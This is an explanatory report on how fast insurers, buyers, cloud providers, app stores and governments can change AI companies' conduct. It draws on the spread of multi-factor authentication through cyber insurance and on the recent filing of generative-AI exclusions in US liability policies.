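# How fast insurers, buyers, cloud providers, app stores and governments can change what AI companies do

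## What the levers are and how their speed can be measured

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) depend on others for insurance, income, computing power and access to customers, and governments set the laws they operate under. A lever is a means by which an outside party can make an AI company change what it does. Insurers, customers, cloud providers and app stores hold private levers. Governments hold public levers, which include statutes, regulators' orders and the terms of government contracts.

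Most work on AI governance has dealt with the levers that governments control. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence should complement regulation, because market pressure is self-enforcing in that a firm that ignores it pays more or loses business. They do not think markets alone can protect society.

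Speed matters because the leading developers now release new models several times a year. If a rule takes four years to change conduct, it will by then apply to different models from the ones that prompted it. But speed doesn't measure which firms a lever affects or how much it changes what they do. A fast lever may affect only the firms that use AI, not those that build it, or it may change a company's paperwork and little else.

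### Five levers

| Lever | Who holds it | What the company stands to lose | How a new rule spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance renewals | Insurers | Cover for its losses | As policies expire, usually once a year |
| Procurement terms | Corporate and government buyers | A contract | At new purchases and contract renewals |
| Cloud provider policies | Companies that rent out computing | Computing power | By notice to existing customers |
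| App store rules | Apple, Google and other store owners | Access to customers | When a company submits or updates an app |
| Legislation | Legislatures, and the regulators and courts that enforce their statutes | Money or permission to operate, through fines, orders and bans | On dates set in the statute |

An insurer can best apply pressure at renewal, when it can raise the price, add a condition or write in an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. It can also offer affirmative cover, which names a risk such as AI error and promises to pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other tools, including monitoring policyholders, leaving them to bear part of each loss and refusing claims from those who broke the policy's terms. When premiums rose in disaster-prone areas, commercial landlords in the United States put on new roofs and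 made other improvements to get better rates, according to Tomei and colleagues.

Insurance also gives a company less reason to prevent accidents, because it expects somebody else to pay for them. Economists call this moral hazard. In Trout's model, insurers reduce harm only when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. This admission is useful because Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

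Buyers act through contracts, and can refuse to sign until the seller accepts an audit, a limit on how it uses data, or liability for errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that governments require outside audits before they buy AI services for fields such as health and defence. It also says that even strong procurement policies are unlikely to deal fully with the risks of the most capable models. A government's purchasing terms apply only to what it buys, and most AI use is outside government.

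Cloud providers and app stores control services that other companies need. An app store is a gatekeeper, a company that others must go through to reach customers, and payment networks are in a similar position. All of these companies' standard terms usually let them suspend a customer, so they can act against a single company without waiting for its contract to end.

Private levers work by agreement, so a company that dislikes one insurer's condition or one cloud provider's policy can look for another insurer or provider. These levers work only if the alternatives are few or impose the same rule. Legislation binds companies that never agreed to it, and they can avoid it only by leaving the market or keeping their product out of the law's scope.

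### Developers and deployers

A developer trains AI models. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable ones. A deployer uses a model in its own product or work. Hospitals, banks and law firms are mostly deployers. Some companies are both. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models and builds them into its search engine.

A lever that changes how organizations use AI may have little effect on the companies that develop it. Suppose an insurer excludes AI errors from a hospital's malpractice policy. The hospital now carries the risk of every note its AI software writes, and it may add a human check or drop the software. The developer whose model runs inside that software loses a little revenue at most. It has a reason to change the model only if many hospitals leave or make a safer model a condition of staying. Conversely, a statute that covers only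 models trained with more than a set amount of computation binds a handful of developers but doesn't stop the hospital from using their models carelessly.

The strength of these levers also depends on a company's size. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. Companies that could pay a loss of that size themselves have little to fear from losing the cover itself. They may still need it to win customers, since Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses. Smaller developers, whose assets are mostly software and staff, are more exposed. A start-up that rents its computing can also lose it, whereas Google, Microsoft and Amazon run their own data centres.

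### The lag and its four parts

The lag of a lever is the time from the event that prompts action to a measurable change in conduct. It has four parts:

- Decision time runs from the prompting event until the lever's holder adopts a rule.
- The notice period runs from adoption until the rule takes effect.
- Reach time is the further wait until the rule applies to a given company, as contracts renew or legal phases begin.
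- Compliance time is what the company then needs to do what the rule requires.

The lag is the sum of these periods. Companies often prepare during the notice period, so to avoid counting the same months twice, compliance time should include only the work that remains once the rule applies to them.

An invented case shows how the parts add up. An insurer covers 1,200 medical practices on twelve-month policies, and 100 of them renew each month. In January, AI software at one practice leaves an allergy out of a patient's record, and the insurer pays a claim. Five months later, the insurer decides to renew cover only for practices whose clinicians check every AI-written note. It gives brokers two months' notice, then applies the requirement as each policy comes up for renewal. Each practice has three months from its renewal to change its software and train its staff.

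| Months | First practice to renew | Middle practice | Last practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Notice period | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reach time | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Compliance time | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lag | 10 | 16 | 22 |

Even with one insurer and one rule, the lag ranges from 10 to 22 months depending on the practice, so anyone citing a single figure has to specify which practice it describes. For the middle practice, the lag is 16 months, 11 of which come after the insurer has decided.

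Economists have long split delays in this way. Milton Friedman's 1948 essay *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* divides the delay in steadying an economy into three parts: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. These only roughly match the four-part lag. Decision time covers Friedman's first part and the beginning of the second. The notice period also belongs to the second, because Friedman counted the administrative delay before a tax change takes effect as part of acting. Compliance time falls in the third. Friedman suspected that the policies quickest to put into action are the slowest to show results. A central bank can buy bonds promptly but may wait longest for the result, while changes in public spending take longest to arrange but then alter employment almost at once. Friedman called much of this analysis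 highly conjectural, and applying it to AI companies would require evidence, but it is still a good reason not to rank levers by how quickly their holders can announce something.

Planning ahead removes only part of the delay. Friedman noted that a government that settled its tax changes in advance would still have to inform taxpayers, print forms and let businesses adjust their procedures. An insurer or an app store that has already written a rule has to take the same steps.

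### Where the clock starts and stops

The same events give very different speeds depending on when the count starts. Suppose the insurer's underwriters circulated a draft of the new term three months after the claim. For the middle practice, the lag is 16 months from the claim, 13 from the draft and 11 from adoption. If a medical journal had described the same software error two years before the claim, the lag from the first known harm would be 40 months.

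The spread is usually wider for statutes, because years can pass between a known harm and a bill, and between a bill and its signature. A comparison that times legislation from the first harm but insurance from the adoption of a clause is biased towards insurance. The fairest starting point for both is the event that prompted the action. Where the record gives only a later date, the measured time is a minimum. Sometimes a proposal comes before the event that people later associate with it. The European Commission, for example, published its draft AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

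Choosing when to end the count needs as much care as choosing when to start it. The earliest possible end point is a change in a policy text, such as new terms of service or a new clause. Texts carry dates, which makes them easy to measure and tempting to rely on. A product's withdrawal is also easy to see, but the company may withdraw it in only one country or bring it back a month later. An outsider usually needs an audit, a test or a leak to confirm a change in practice, where people or systems do something differently. Most rules are meant to reduce harm, but a fall in harm comes last, if at all, and is affected by many other causes.

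Paper compliance means that a company meets a rule's formal requirements without making the change the rule was meant to produce. In the invented case, clinicians could click "reviewed" on every note without reading any. A lag measured only until the box is ticked therefore shows how fast companies complete the paperwork, which may be faster than they change their practice. Insurers have sometimes made paper compliance worse. Among the failures documented by critics of regulation by insurance, Trout lists insurers who encouraged policyholders to avoid liability with "box-checking exercises" or by hiding information.

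### The pacing problem

The general worry is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. This is usually called the pacing problem, a name that Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, used in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). The name comes from the Pacing Project, which Marchant conceived with his colleagues Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) brought the project's work together.

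In a chapter of that book, Marchant argues that legislators write laws as if circumstances won't change. The US Congress, for example, tied clean-air duties to one ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically. Marchant also argues that the institutions that could correct legislators' mistakes have become slower. Lawyers call the slowing of American rulemaking "ossification". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, traces it to layers of required analysis, executive oversight and court review, which lead agency lawyers to draft each rule with a future lawsuit in mind.

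Some of the delay is deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* defends regulators who wait until they understand a technology, since many innovations fizzle out and an early rule may cover too much or too little. The drawback of waiting is part of the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes its central claim: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, the technology is part of the economy, and change is slow and expensive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

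Dickinson accepts that law is slow but argues that legislatures should not try to keep up with technology, because contract, tort and fraud law already cover most of the harm, and courts can apply a broad standard such as reasonable care to facts that no legislator foresaw. Relying on existing law removes the wait for a new rule, but a lawsuit can still start only after somebody has been hurt. Dickinson's account of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, offered as a warning about technology-specific statutes, also shows how slow courts can be. Federal appeals courts disagreed for decades about what "exceeds authorized access" meant, until the Supreme Court settled the question in 2021.

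Private levers avoid the procedures that slow agencies down, which is much of their appeal, but they still face Collingridge's dilemma. An insurer has to price a risk before it has many claims to learn from, and Trout calls frontier AI a classic case of the dilemma. Trout hopes insurers will adjust their prices and conditions as evidence comes in, faster than a legislature would amend a statute.

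### Limits of comparison with the past

Most of the completed cases come from earlier technologies, and they are a biased sample. Insurance conditions that spread through an industry leave standards and written histories, while conditions that clients ignored leave almost no record. Trout remarks that both sides of the insurance debate had been content to collect examples of success or failure. A lever that never changed conduct also has no end date, so any average lag leaves it out and is too short as a result. A fairer count would include such cases and record their lag as at least the time elapsed so far.

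It is even harder to tell which lever caused a change, because levers seldom act alone. Tobacco is the best-studied example. Smoking bans, taxes and other controls tend to arrive in the same places, and *Strengthening tobacco control research* warns that evaluations often fail to separate their effects. *Evaluating the Health Impact of Large-Scale Public Policy Changes* reviews one standard method, difference-in-differences, in which researchers measure how much an outcome changed where a policy applied and subtract the change over the same period where it did not. The method needs an unaffected group whose trend the affected group would have matched without the policy. There are enough deployers to supply such a group, but there are only a few frontier developers, and they face much the same customers, laws and press coverage at the same time. The evidence about frontier developers will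 therefore mostly be dates, documents and the companies' stated reasons.

Rules also differ in how much they require. If the insurer in the invented case had asked only for a written policy on AI, each practice could have complied in an afternoon. The middle practice's lag would have dropped from 16 months to 13, but the policy might not have made any patient safer.

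## Insurance renewals: what cyber insurers changed

Cyber insurance pays a company's costs after a hack or a data leak. It is a useful precedent for AI because the technology it covers changes faster than insurers can collect claims data, and its insurers have already faced a surge of losses and set new conditions for coverage. The best-documented condition is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone.

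### From losses to new terms

Before 2019, most cyber attacks were thefts of personal data. Claims for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, began to climb steeply in 2019, according to Risk & Insurance's *Multi-Factor Authentication Is a Must, and Other Findings* (2021). Insurers' cyber loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out on claims, rose from 44.8% in 2019 to 67.8% in 2020. Over the same period, the average ransom paid in the United States rose from $43,600 to $169,500, and it reached $220,300 in early 2021, according to *Cyber Insurance*, a report by the insurance broker Howden.

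Insurers pass part of their risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. The contracts between them, called treaties, usually run for a year, and many renew in January. At the January 2021 renewals, cyber reinsurers got smaller price rises than most had hoped for and concentrated on contract terms and the information they wanted from insurers, according to Howden's *Cyber*. In a later round, they cut the commissions they paid insurers and, in some treaties, lowered the cap on the losses they would share, as Reinsurance News reported. It is hard to say how much of what followed was due to reinsurers, because insurers had also become less profitable on the risk they kept and would probably have tightened their terms anyway.

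By late 2021, cyber insurers wanted a separate application form for ransomware, and some turned the answers into a score that affected price and cover, according to Brown & Brown's *Cyber Market Update Q3 2021* (2021). Some raised the retention, the amount a policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, by up to 500%. Some put a separate, lower limit on ransomware losses. S&P Global's *Reinsurers Could Unlock The Cyber Insurance Market* forecast that insurers would try to keep raising retentions through 2023.

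Policyholders faced these changes when they renewed. By mid-2022, cover cost on average more than twice what it had a year earlier, and many buyers got less protection, according to the broker Howden's *Cyber Insurance* (2022). Insurers typically refused to cover companies with weak controls instead of charging them more, according to a webinar by the broker Aon, reported in Insurance Day's *Aon warns of ‘great shift’ on cyber insurability*.

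Some companies responded by buying less insurance. *Cybersecurity Insurance and Employee Benefit Plans* (Marlin, 2022), a written statement published by the US Department of Labor, reports that more clients were lowering their limits than raising them. The reasons included tight budgets, security too weak to attract insurers and a shortage of cover. A company with less cover to lose has less reason to do what its insurer wants.

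### The arithmetic of renewal

When twelve-month policies renew evenly through the year, as in the invented example of the medical practices, new terms have reached *t*/12 of them after *t* months, and the average wait is six months. For policies that last *T* months, the share is *t*/*T* and the average wait is *T*/2 months, so the average wait for three-year policies would be 18 months.

A whole market moves more slowly than one insurer, because insurers don't all adopt a condition in the same month. Suppose insurers of equal size adopt it at an even pace over one year, and nobody switches insurer. After *t* months, *t*/12 of the insurers have adopted the condition. On average they adopted it *t*/2 months ago, so each has reached about *t*/24 of its policyholders. Multiplying the two gives the share of the whole market:

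share reached = (*t*/12) × (*t*/24) = *t*²/288, for the first twelve months

After six months, the condition applies to only an eighth of policies, whereas a single insurer would have applied it to half of its own. It applies to half of all policies after a year and to all of them after two years.

Regulators and reinsurers can add delay before the first renewal. In another invented case, ransomware losses jump at the start of July. The insurer's reinsurance treaty renews on 1 January, and the reinsurer makes MFA a condition. The insurer takes two months to rewrite its policy and then files the wording with state insurance regulators, who take three months to approve it. From 1 June, the new condition applies to each policyholder when its policy renews, and the policyholder then has two months to comply.

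| Months since losses jumped | Policies renewed on the new terms | Policyholders that have complied |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 17% | 0% |
| 17 | 50% | 33% |
| 19 | 67% | 50% |
| 23 | 100% | 83% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

Half of policyholders have complied after 19 months, and no policy changes in the first 11. The insurer could avoid the three months of filing if it changed only its application questions and rejected companies that gave the wrong answers, provided that this needed no approval. Policyholders can also save time. Gallagher's *Cyber Market Update* (2023) advises clients to ask for the forms well before renewal, so that they can install whatever the insurer now wants.

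### Cancelling in mid-term

Some contracts let an insurer act before renewal. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran, and Iran threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Shipowners insure their liabilities through mutual insurers called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. One club, the West of England, received a notice of cancellation from its reinsurers and passed it on to its members with 72 hours' notice from 1 March (Mertens 2026, *Notice of Cancellation in respect of non-mutual War Risk Business*). Dyson (2026) reported that all 12 clubs in the group that covers about 90% of ocean-going tonnage gave 72 hours' notice on parts of their war cover.

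The notices took effect by 5 March, five days after the fighting began. In a faster second round on 12 March, reinsurers gave the UK P&I Club 24 hours' notice on cover for passage through the strait, and the club gave its members the same notice that day (Beveridge, 2026, *Extension of Cover for War Liabilities in the Persian/Arabian Gulf*). After that, a ship with this cover needed the club's approval and an agreed price before each passage. As in cyber insurance, the changes passed from reinsurer to insurer to policyholder, but they did not have to wait for annual renewals.

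It is much less clear that the cancellations stopped the ships. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, calls the withdrawal of cover a major factor in making the passage too economically risky for shipowners. The Lloyd’s Market Association (2026), which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, denied this. It said cover was still on sale, the clubs' mutual liability cover can't be cancelled, and ships stayed put because masters and owners feared for their crews. At least 11 people had died by 23 March, when it issued the statement.

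The association has an obvious interest in that account, and on 3 March a broker told Dyson that a tanker might struggle to find an underwriter. But by 5 March another broker said underwriters would cover ships going both in and out, according to Bloomberg's *War Insurance Available for Ships Crossing Hormuz, LMA Says* (2026). *Insurers Say War Cover Still Available for Gulf Voyages* (Schuler, 2026) reported that at least 40 vessels had passed through since 1 March and that insurers were selling cover one voyage at a time.

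Before the fighting, war cover for a ship's hull cost around 0.25% of the ship's value. Dyson's broker was now seeing prices of up to 1% for seven days in the Gulf, even for ships that stayed out of the strait. On a $100 million tanker, that is a rise from $250,000 to up to $1 million. Hormuz shows how fast insurers can change their terms, but it is poor evidence that the terms changed conduct, because missiles and drones arrived in the same week and could have changed it themselves.

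Shipowners let insurers cancel their war cover at three days' notice, a term most policyholders wouldn't accept, because it keeps the peacetime price very low. The Lloyd's Market Association compares that price to insuring a family car for under £1 a year.

### How MFA became a condition of cover

Insurers chose MFA because many attackers log in with stolen credentials. Okta's *Cyber Insurance Providers Are Now Requiring Multi-Factor Authentication* (2021) cites one year's figures from the telecoms company Verizon, in which stolen credentials featured in 61% of breaches. MFA is also cheap, because many companies already owned software that included it and others could add it for as little as $3 per employee per month, according to the insurance broker Steve Robinson's PropertyCasualty360 article *For cyber insurance, it's MFA or the highway*.

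Insurers' demand for MFA spread over about a year. According to Insurance Times (2022), the spike in claims that drew attention to MFA came at the end of 2020. In July 2021 Okta, which had a reason to publicise the trend because it sells login software, wrote that many insurers now required MFA. By October 2021, Robinson wrote, nearly all insurers required it for remote access to sensitive information or soon would. He noticed a marked change in the market after the May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier. The few insurers that didn't insist on MFA scanned applicants' systems and looked for other safeguards. Gallagher, writing for British clients, says every insurer required MFA from early 2022.

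About ten months passed between the end of 2020 and October 2021, and the average wait for renewal adds six, making the lag about 16 months. But ransomware claims had been rising since 2019. Measured from mid-2019, near-agreement among insurers took 27 months, and the typical policyholder of a late-moving insurer would have met the condition after 33. Customers of the first insurers to act met it sooner.

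### How many companies adopted it

The best before-and-after figures come from Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report* (2023), which tracks the share of users at its corporate customers who signed in with MFA in a given month. Before the pandemic, that share grew by about 5 percentage points a year. It jumped from 35% to 50% between February and March 2020, as lockdowns sent office staff home and employers hurried to secure remote logins, and reached 64% by January 2023.

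These dates don't fit well with the idea that insurers drove adoption. The one large jump came before insurers made their demands. From March 2020 to January 2023 the share rose by 14 points, or about 5 points a year, the same pace as before the pandemic. It grew slightly faster in the last of those years, by 6 points.

Okta's figures could miss some of the insurers' influence. Its customers had already bought a product that offers MFA, so the figures provide little information about companies that bought their first such product to satisfy an insurer. They also don't separate insured companies from uninsured ones, and a fair test would need to compare the two.

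A rough comparison by industry gives no sign that the industries under the most pressure from insurers increased their use of MFA the most. In 2021, insurers were most selective with education, government, healthcare, construction and manufacturing, according to Risk & Insurance. In January 2023, Okta found that MFA use was 48% in government and 56% in healthcare, both well below average, but 74% in construction. Okta attributes the low figures partly to old software that accepts only passwords, and its count leaves out government staff who log in with smart cards.

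Other surveys and company records have no earlier figure for comparison. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* (2022) found that 22% of customers of its cloud identity service had strong authentication in December 2021, two months after Robinson's article. Microsoft had no comparable number for previous years, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft dangerous mismatch in security battle due to slow MFA adoption*. A July 2022 Cyber Readiness Institute survey found that 54% of small and medium-sized businesses did not use MFA, according to Insurance Journal's *What Cyber Underwriters Miss*.

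| Date | What the source counted | Share using MFA |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Users at Okta's corporate customers | 35% |
| March 2020 | The same | 50% |
| October 2021 | Businesses worldwide, from reports cited by PropertyCasualty360 | 57% |
| December 2021 | Customers of Microsoft's cloud identity service | 22% |
| July 2022 | Small and medium-sized businesses | At most 46% |
| January 2023 | Users at Okta's corporate customers | 64% |

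Only the three Okta rows track the same measure over time. The other rows count customers or businesses, and a business may count as using MFA even if only some of its staff have it.

Insurers were also not the only ones asking for MFA. Okta attributes the rise in its use to the pandemic and well-publicised attacks, and its *Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2024* adds regulators and standards bodies around the world. A government order requires US federal agencies to use MFA. Overall use has grown only modestly since, according to SC Media's *Phishing-resistant authentication is taking off*, although Okta made MFA compulsory for its customers' administrators, the kind of step only a technology supplier can take.

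### Paper compliance

Most insurers checked for multi-factor authentication (MFA) by asking applicants whether they used it. At a 2022 conference that Insurance Journal covered, Eric Skinner of the security company Trend Micro said that a yes-or-no question left a large grey area, since companies often exempted executives who found the extra step inconvenient. Preston Miller, whose team at Palo Alto Networks responds to breaches, often found MFA switched on but not fully configured, or older accounts that let an attacker in another way. John Merchant, an underwriter, conceded the point. An insurer that sells policies in volume often can't do more than ask whether the control is in place.

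Travelers, a large American insurer, learned about one customer's security controls only after an attack. In March 2022, the president of International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, signed an application for cyber insurance and a statement about the company's use of multi-factor authentication (MFA). The policy, worth $1 million according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), began on 4 April, and ransomware hit ICS in May.

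Travelers sued on 6 July, alleging that ICS had claimed to require MFA for email, remote access and its servers but used it only on its firewall. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) described the suit as possibly one of the first court filings of its kind. The court never had to decide whether the allegation was true, because on 26 August the two sides asked it to declare the policy void from its first day, leaving ICS without cover for the attack or anything else (Insurance Journal, 2022).

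A threat like this gives companies a reason to answer honestly. The case also moved fast, with less than five months between the start of the policy and the agreement to cancel it. But the threat doesn't improve security at a company that believes its own wrong answer. Cancellation also comes too late to protect the company's customers and suppliers, who suffer from an attack whether or not the insurer pays.

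### Whether security improved

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurance did little for security. The paper begins with a meeting that the US Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked and charge lower premiums to customers who used them. Officials also expected insurers to revise policies every year to keep up with hackers, while a single regulation could take many years.

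Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the plan failed because insurers lacked information. Companies hid most incidents, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. The ransomware surge of 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers so badly that they doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers learned little from questionnaires about how well a company had set up its defences. Brokers and clients resisted closer inspection, and an insurer that insisted on it risked losing business to a rival.

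Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so companies saved little by improving their security. Insurers also lacked good evidence on which safeguards to demand. The lawyers they hired to manage breaches sometimes kept the details out of the record in case plaintiffs used them in court. In April 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan published research that matched claims to questionnaire answers. Nearly all insurers had settled on multi-factor authentication well over a year earlier. Marsh McLennan said that many organizations still chose controls based on expert opinion instead of data.

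The CSIS paper takes the opposite view, calling insurance "the only regulator that operated at the speed of the technology". It argues that Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s but passed laws only for particular sectors or problems, so corporate security in practice was whatever underwriters required. Microsoft's 22% is hard to reconcile with that last claim. But the paper also says that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never built a way to verify what policyholders told them.

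In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies to Schwarcz and Wolff. Insurers have begun to scan policyholders' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, instead of relying only on an annual form. They have also agreed to require MFA and endpoint detection, software that watches each computer for signs of attack. Trout argues that this agreement shows some safeguards stay useful even as attackers adapt.

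Much of the disagreement is about whether insurers need accurate prices to influence a company. Schwarcz and Wolff are persuasive about prices. But MFA spread through the market as a condition of cover, and an insurer can refuse a company without knowing exactly how much riskier it is. According to Okta, security specialists already agreed that MFA was essential, so insurers didn't have to work out which safeguard to require. They made this inexpensive measure a near-universal condition in about a year, which is quick compared with legislation. They would have had a harder time with a new risk for which nobody had yet found a comparable safeguard.

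Insurers' results improved after 2021, but higher premiums could explain the improvement. The US cyber loss ratio fell from 67% in 2021 to 45% in 2022, according to *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022* (Ayers, 2023). Premiums rose by 50% in the same year, to $7.22 billion, which would have cut the ratio to about 45% even if the dollar value of claims had stayed the same. Losses per policy may still have fallen if some of the extra premium came from new customers. In 2022, Howden saw signs that ransomware attacks were becoming less frequent, but attributed this partly to law enforcement and to the war in Ukraine, which had occupied gangs on both sides.

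Differences between insurers are stronger evidence. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the quarter of large US cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios did 29% better than the market on average over eight years. The paper argues that accurate pricing can't explain the whole gap and that required controls and security advice must account for some of it. It also lists careful customer selection as a cause, and an insurer that turns away every company without MFA will report lower losses even if none of those companies ever installs it.

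## Insurance for AI: exclusions, new cover and the reach to developers

When ransomware losses rose, cyber insurers asked policyholders for a safeguard, but many American insurers have prepared to stop covering losses from AI. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so by default they covered the harm it caused. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

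### What the new forms remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the analytics company Verisk, drafts the standard wording on which most American insurers base their commercial general liability policies. These basic policies pay when a business injures somebody, damages property or commits a wrong such as libel. In July 2025 ISO published forms that exclude generative AI, for use from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sets out the three versions, using Verisk's own descriptions.

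| Form | Cover it removes for harm arising out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (libel, for example) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed operations cover, which deals with goods already sold and jobs already finished |

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images or code. The exclusion does not depend on how much of the work the AI did. If a contractor uses AI for only one estimate and that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply, according to Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, quoted in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

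Courts will decide how broadly to read "arising out of". They normally read exclusions narrowly and in the policyholder's favour, according to *“A-Eye” on Coverage* by the law firm Jones Day. As of July 2026, no leading case had tested the new wording.

Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W.R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and officers, professional errors and the managers of benefit plans. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a defendant could therefore lose its cover just because the plaintiff's complaint mentions AI.

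### How far the exclusions had spread by late 2026

Insurers began filing the ISO forms with state regulators one month after publication. Rosanes reported that Trades Coverage found no such filings in mid-2025 and 4,078 records by 31 July 2026, across 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were in force. New filings peaked at 413 in February. Each record belongs to one state, so an insurer that files nationwide appears dozens of times. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups had filed.

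A filing lets an insurer use an AI exclusion but doesn't add it to any policy. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, written for independent insurance agents, calls it a "back-pocket tool". Some states let an insurer use new policy wording unless the regulator objects within a set time, so insurers file early to start that period. They may then add the exclusion only for the customers they consider riskiest. AIG has filed for an exclusion and says it has no current plans to use it.

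Regulators have seldom refused these requests. The technology news site The Information found that states had approved more than 80% of those from large insurers, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurance filings, found an approval rate of only about 41% in the first months of 2026, but also that regulators had rejected less than 1%, so most of the rest were probably still waiting for a decision. Regulators who objected often said the wording was too broad or didn't define generative AI properly.

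Nobody has published a count of the policies that now contain an exclusion. The "thousands" in the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, comes from a count of filings. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. At least one insurer had used similar wording by March, when the law firm Haynes Boone quoted an AI exclusion from an actual policy. In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

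Annual renewals limit the share of customers the exclusion could have reached. An insurer that added it to every policy renewed from 1 January 2026 would have reached eleven-twelfths of its customers by the start of December. An insurer whose exclusion took effect at the end of July would have reached a third by then, and would need until July 2027 to reach the rest. The actual shares are lower because insurers can choose which customers get the clause.

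The median policyholder of the fastest insurers could have received the exclusion about a year after ISO published it, after six months of notice and a six-month wait for renewal. Cyber insurers spread multi-factor authentication at roughly the same pace. The decision itself was slow, as ISO published its forms about 32 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Competition among insurers may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Cyber insurers could dictate terms in 2021 because cover was scarce. But in the first quarter of 2026, premiums fell in nine lines of business insurance and brokers reported more flexible terms, according to Insurance Journal's *‘Decisive Sign of a Softened Market’* (2026). The nine included cyber and directors' and officers' cover, but not general liability. Brokers interviewed for Insurance Business' *Are AI exclusions in D&O becoming inevitable?* expect AI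 exclusions to reach directors' and officers' policies eventually, but not until the pattern of claims is clearer. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive when every business uses AI. Some insurers may prefer to cover AI risks and charge for them.

### Whether an exclusion changes conduct

In a paper, CSIS describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal". It argues that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal, so exclusions will slow AI adoption. Among other remedies, it recommends licensed private verifiers for AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the paper.

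No survey or case study has yet shown a company cutting back on AI because of an exclusion. AI use is growing among contractors, one of the groups with most to lose from the ISO forms. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders by the software company ServiceTitan, 38% said that AI had a measurable effect on their business, up from 17% a year earlier. Many of them had probably not yet been offered a renewal containing the exclusion, so the figure is weak evidence of how they will respond to it.

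A company may also keep using AI and accept the loss of cover. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A business that has never had an AI claim may not miss the cover much. In a 2025 survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than two-thirds of 600 corporate insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. They would apparently rather pay more than give up the technology, although the survey did not commit them to paying.

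Many companies may not notice that they have lost cover for AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company sells AI risk evidence to insurers, saying that most companies have lost protection "unbeknownst to them", though she gives no survey figures. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, tells brokers that most of their clients haven't checked their cover. The law firm Fenwick explains that even a careful reader could miss the change, because an insurer can narrow cover through a definition, a revised base form or a question on the application instead of a clause headed "AI exclusion".

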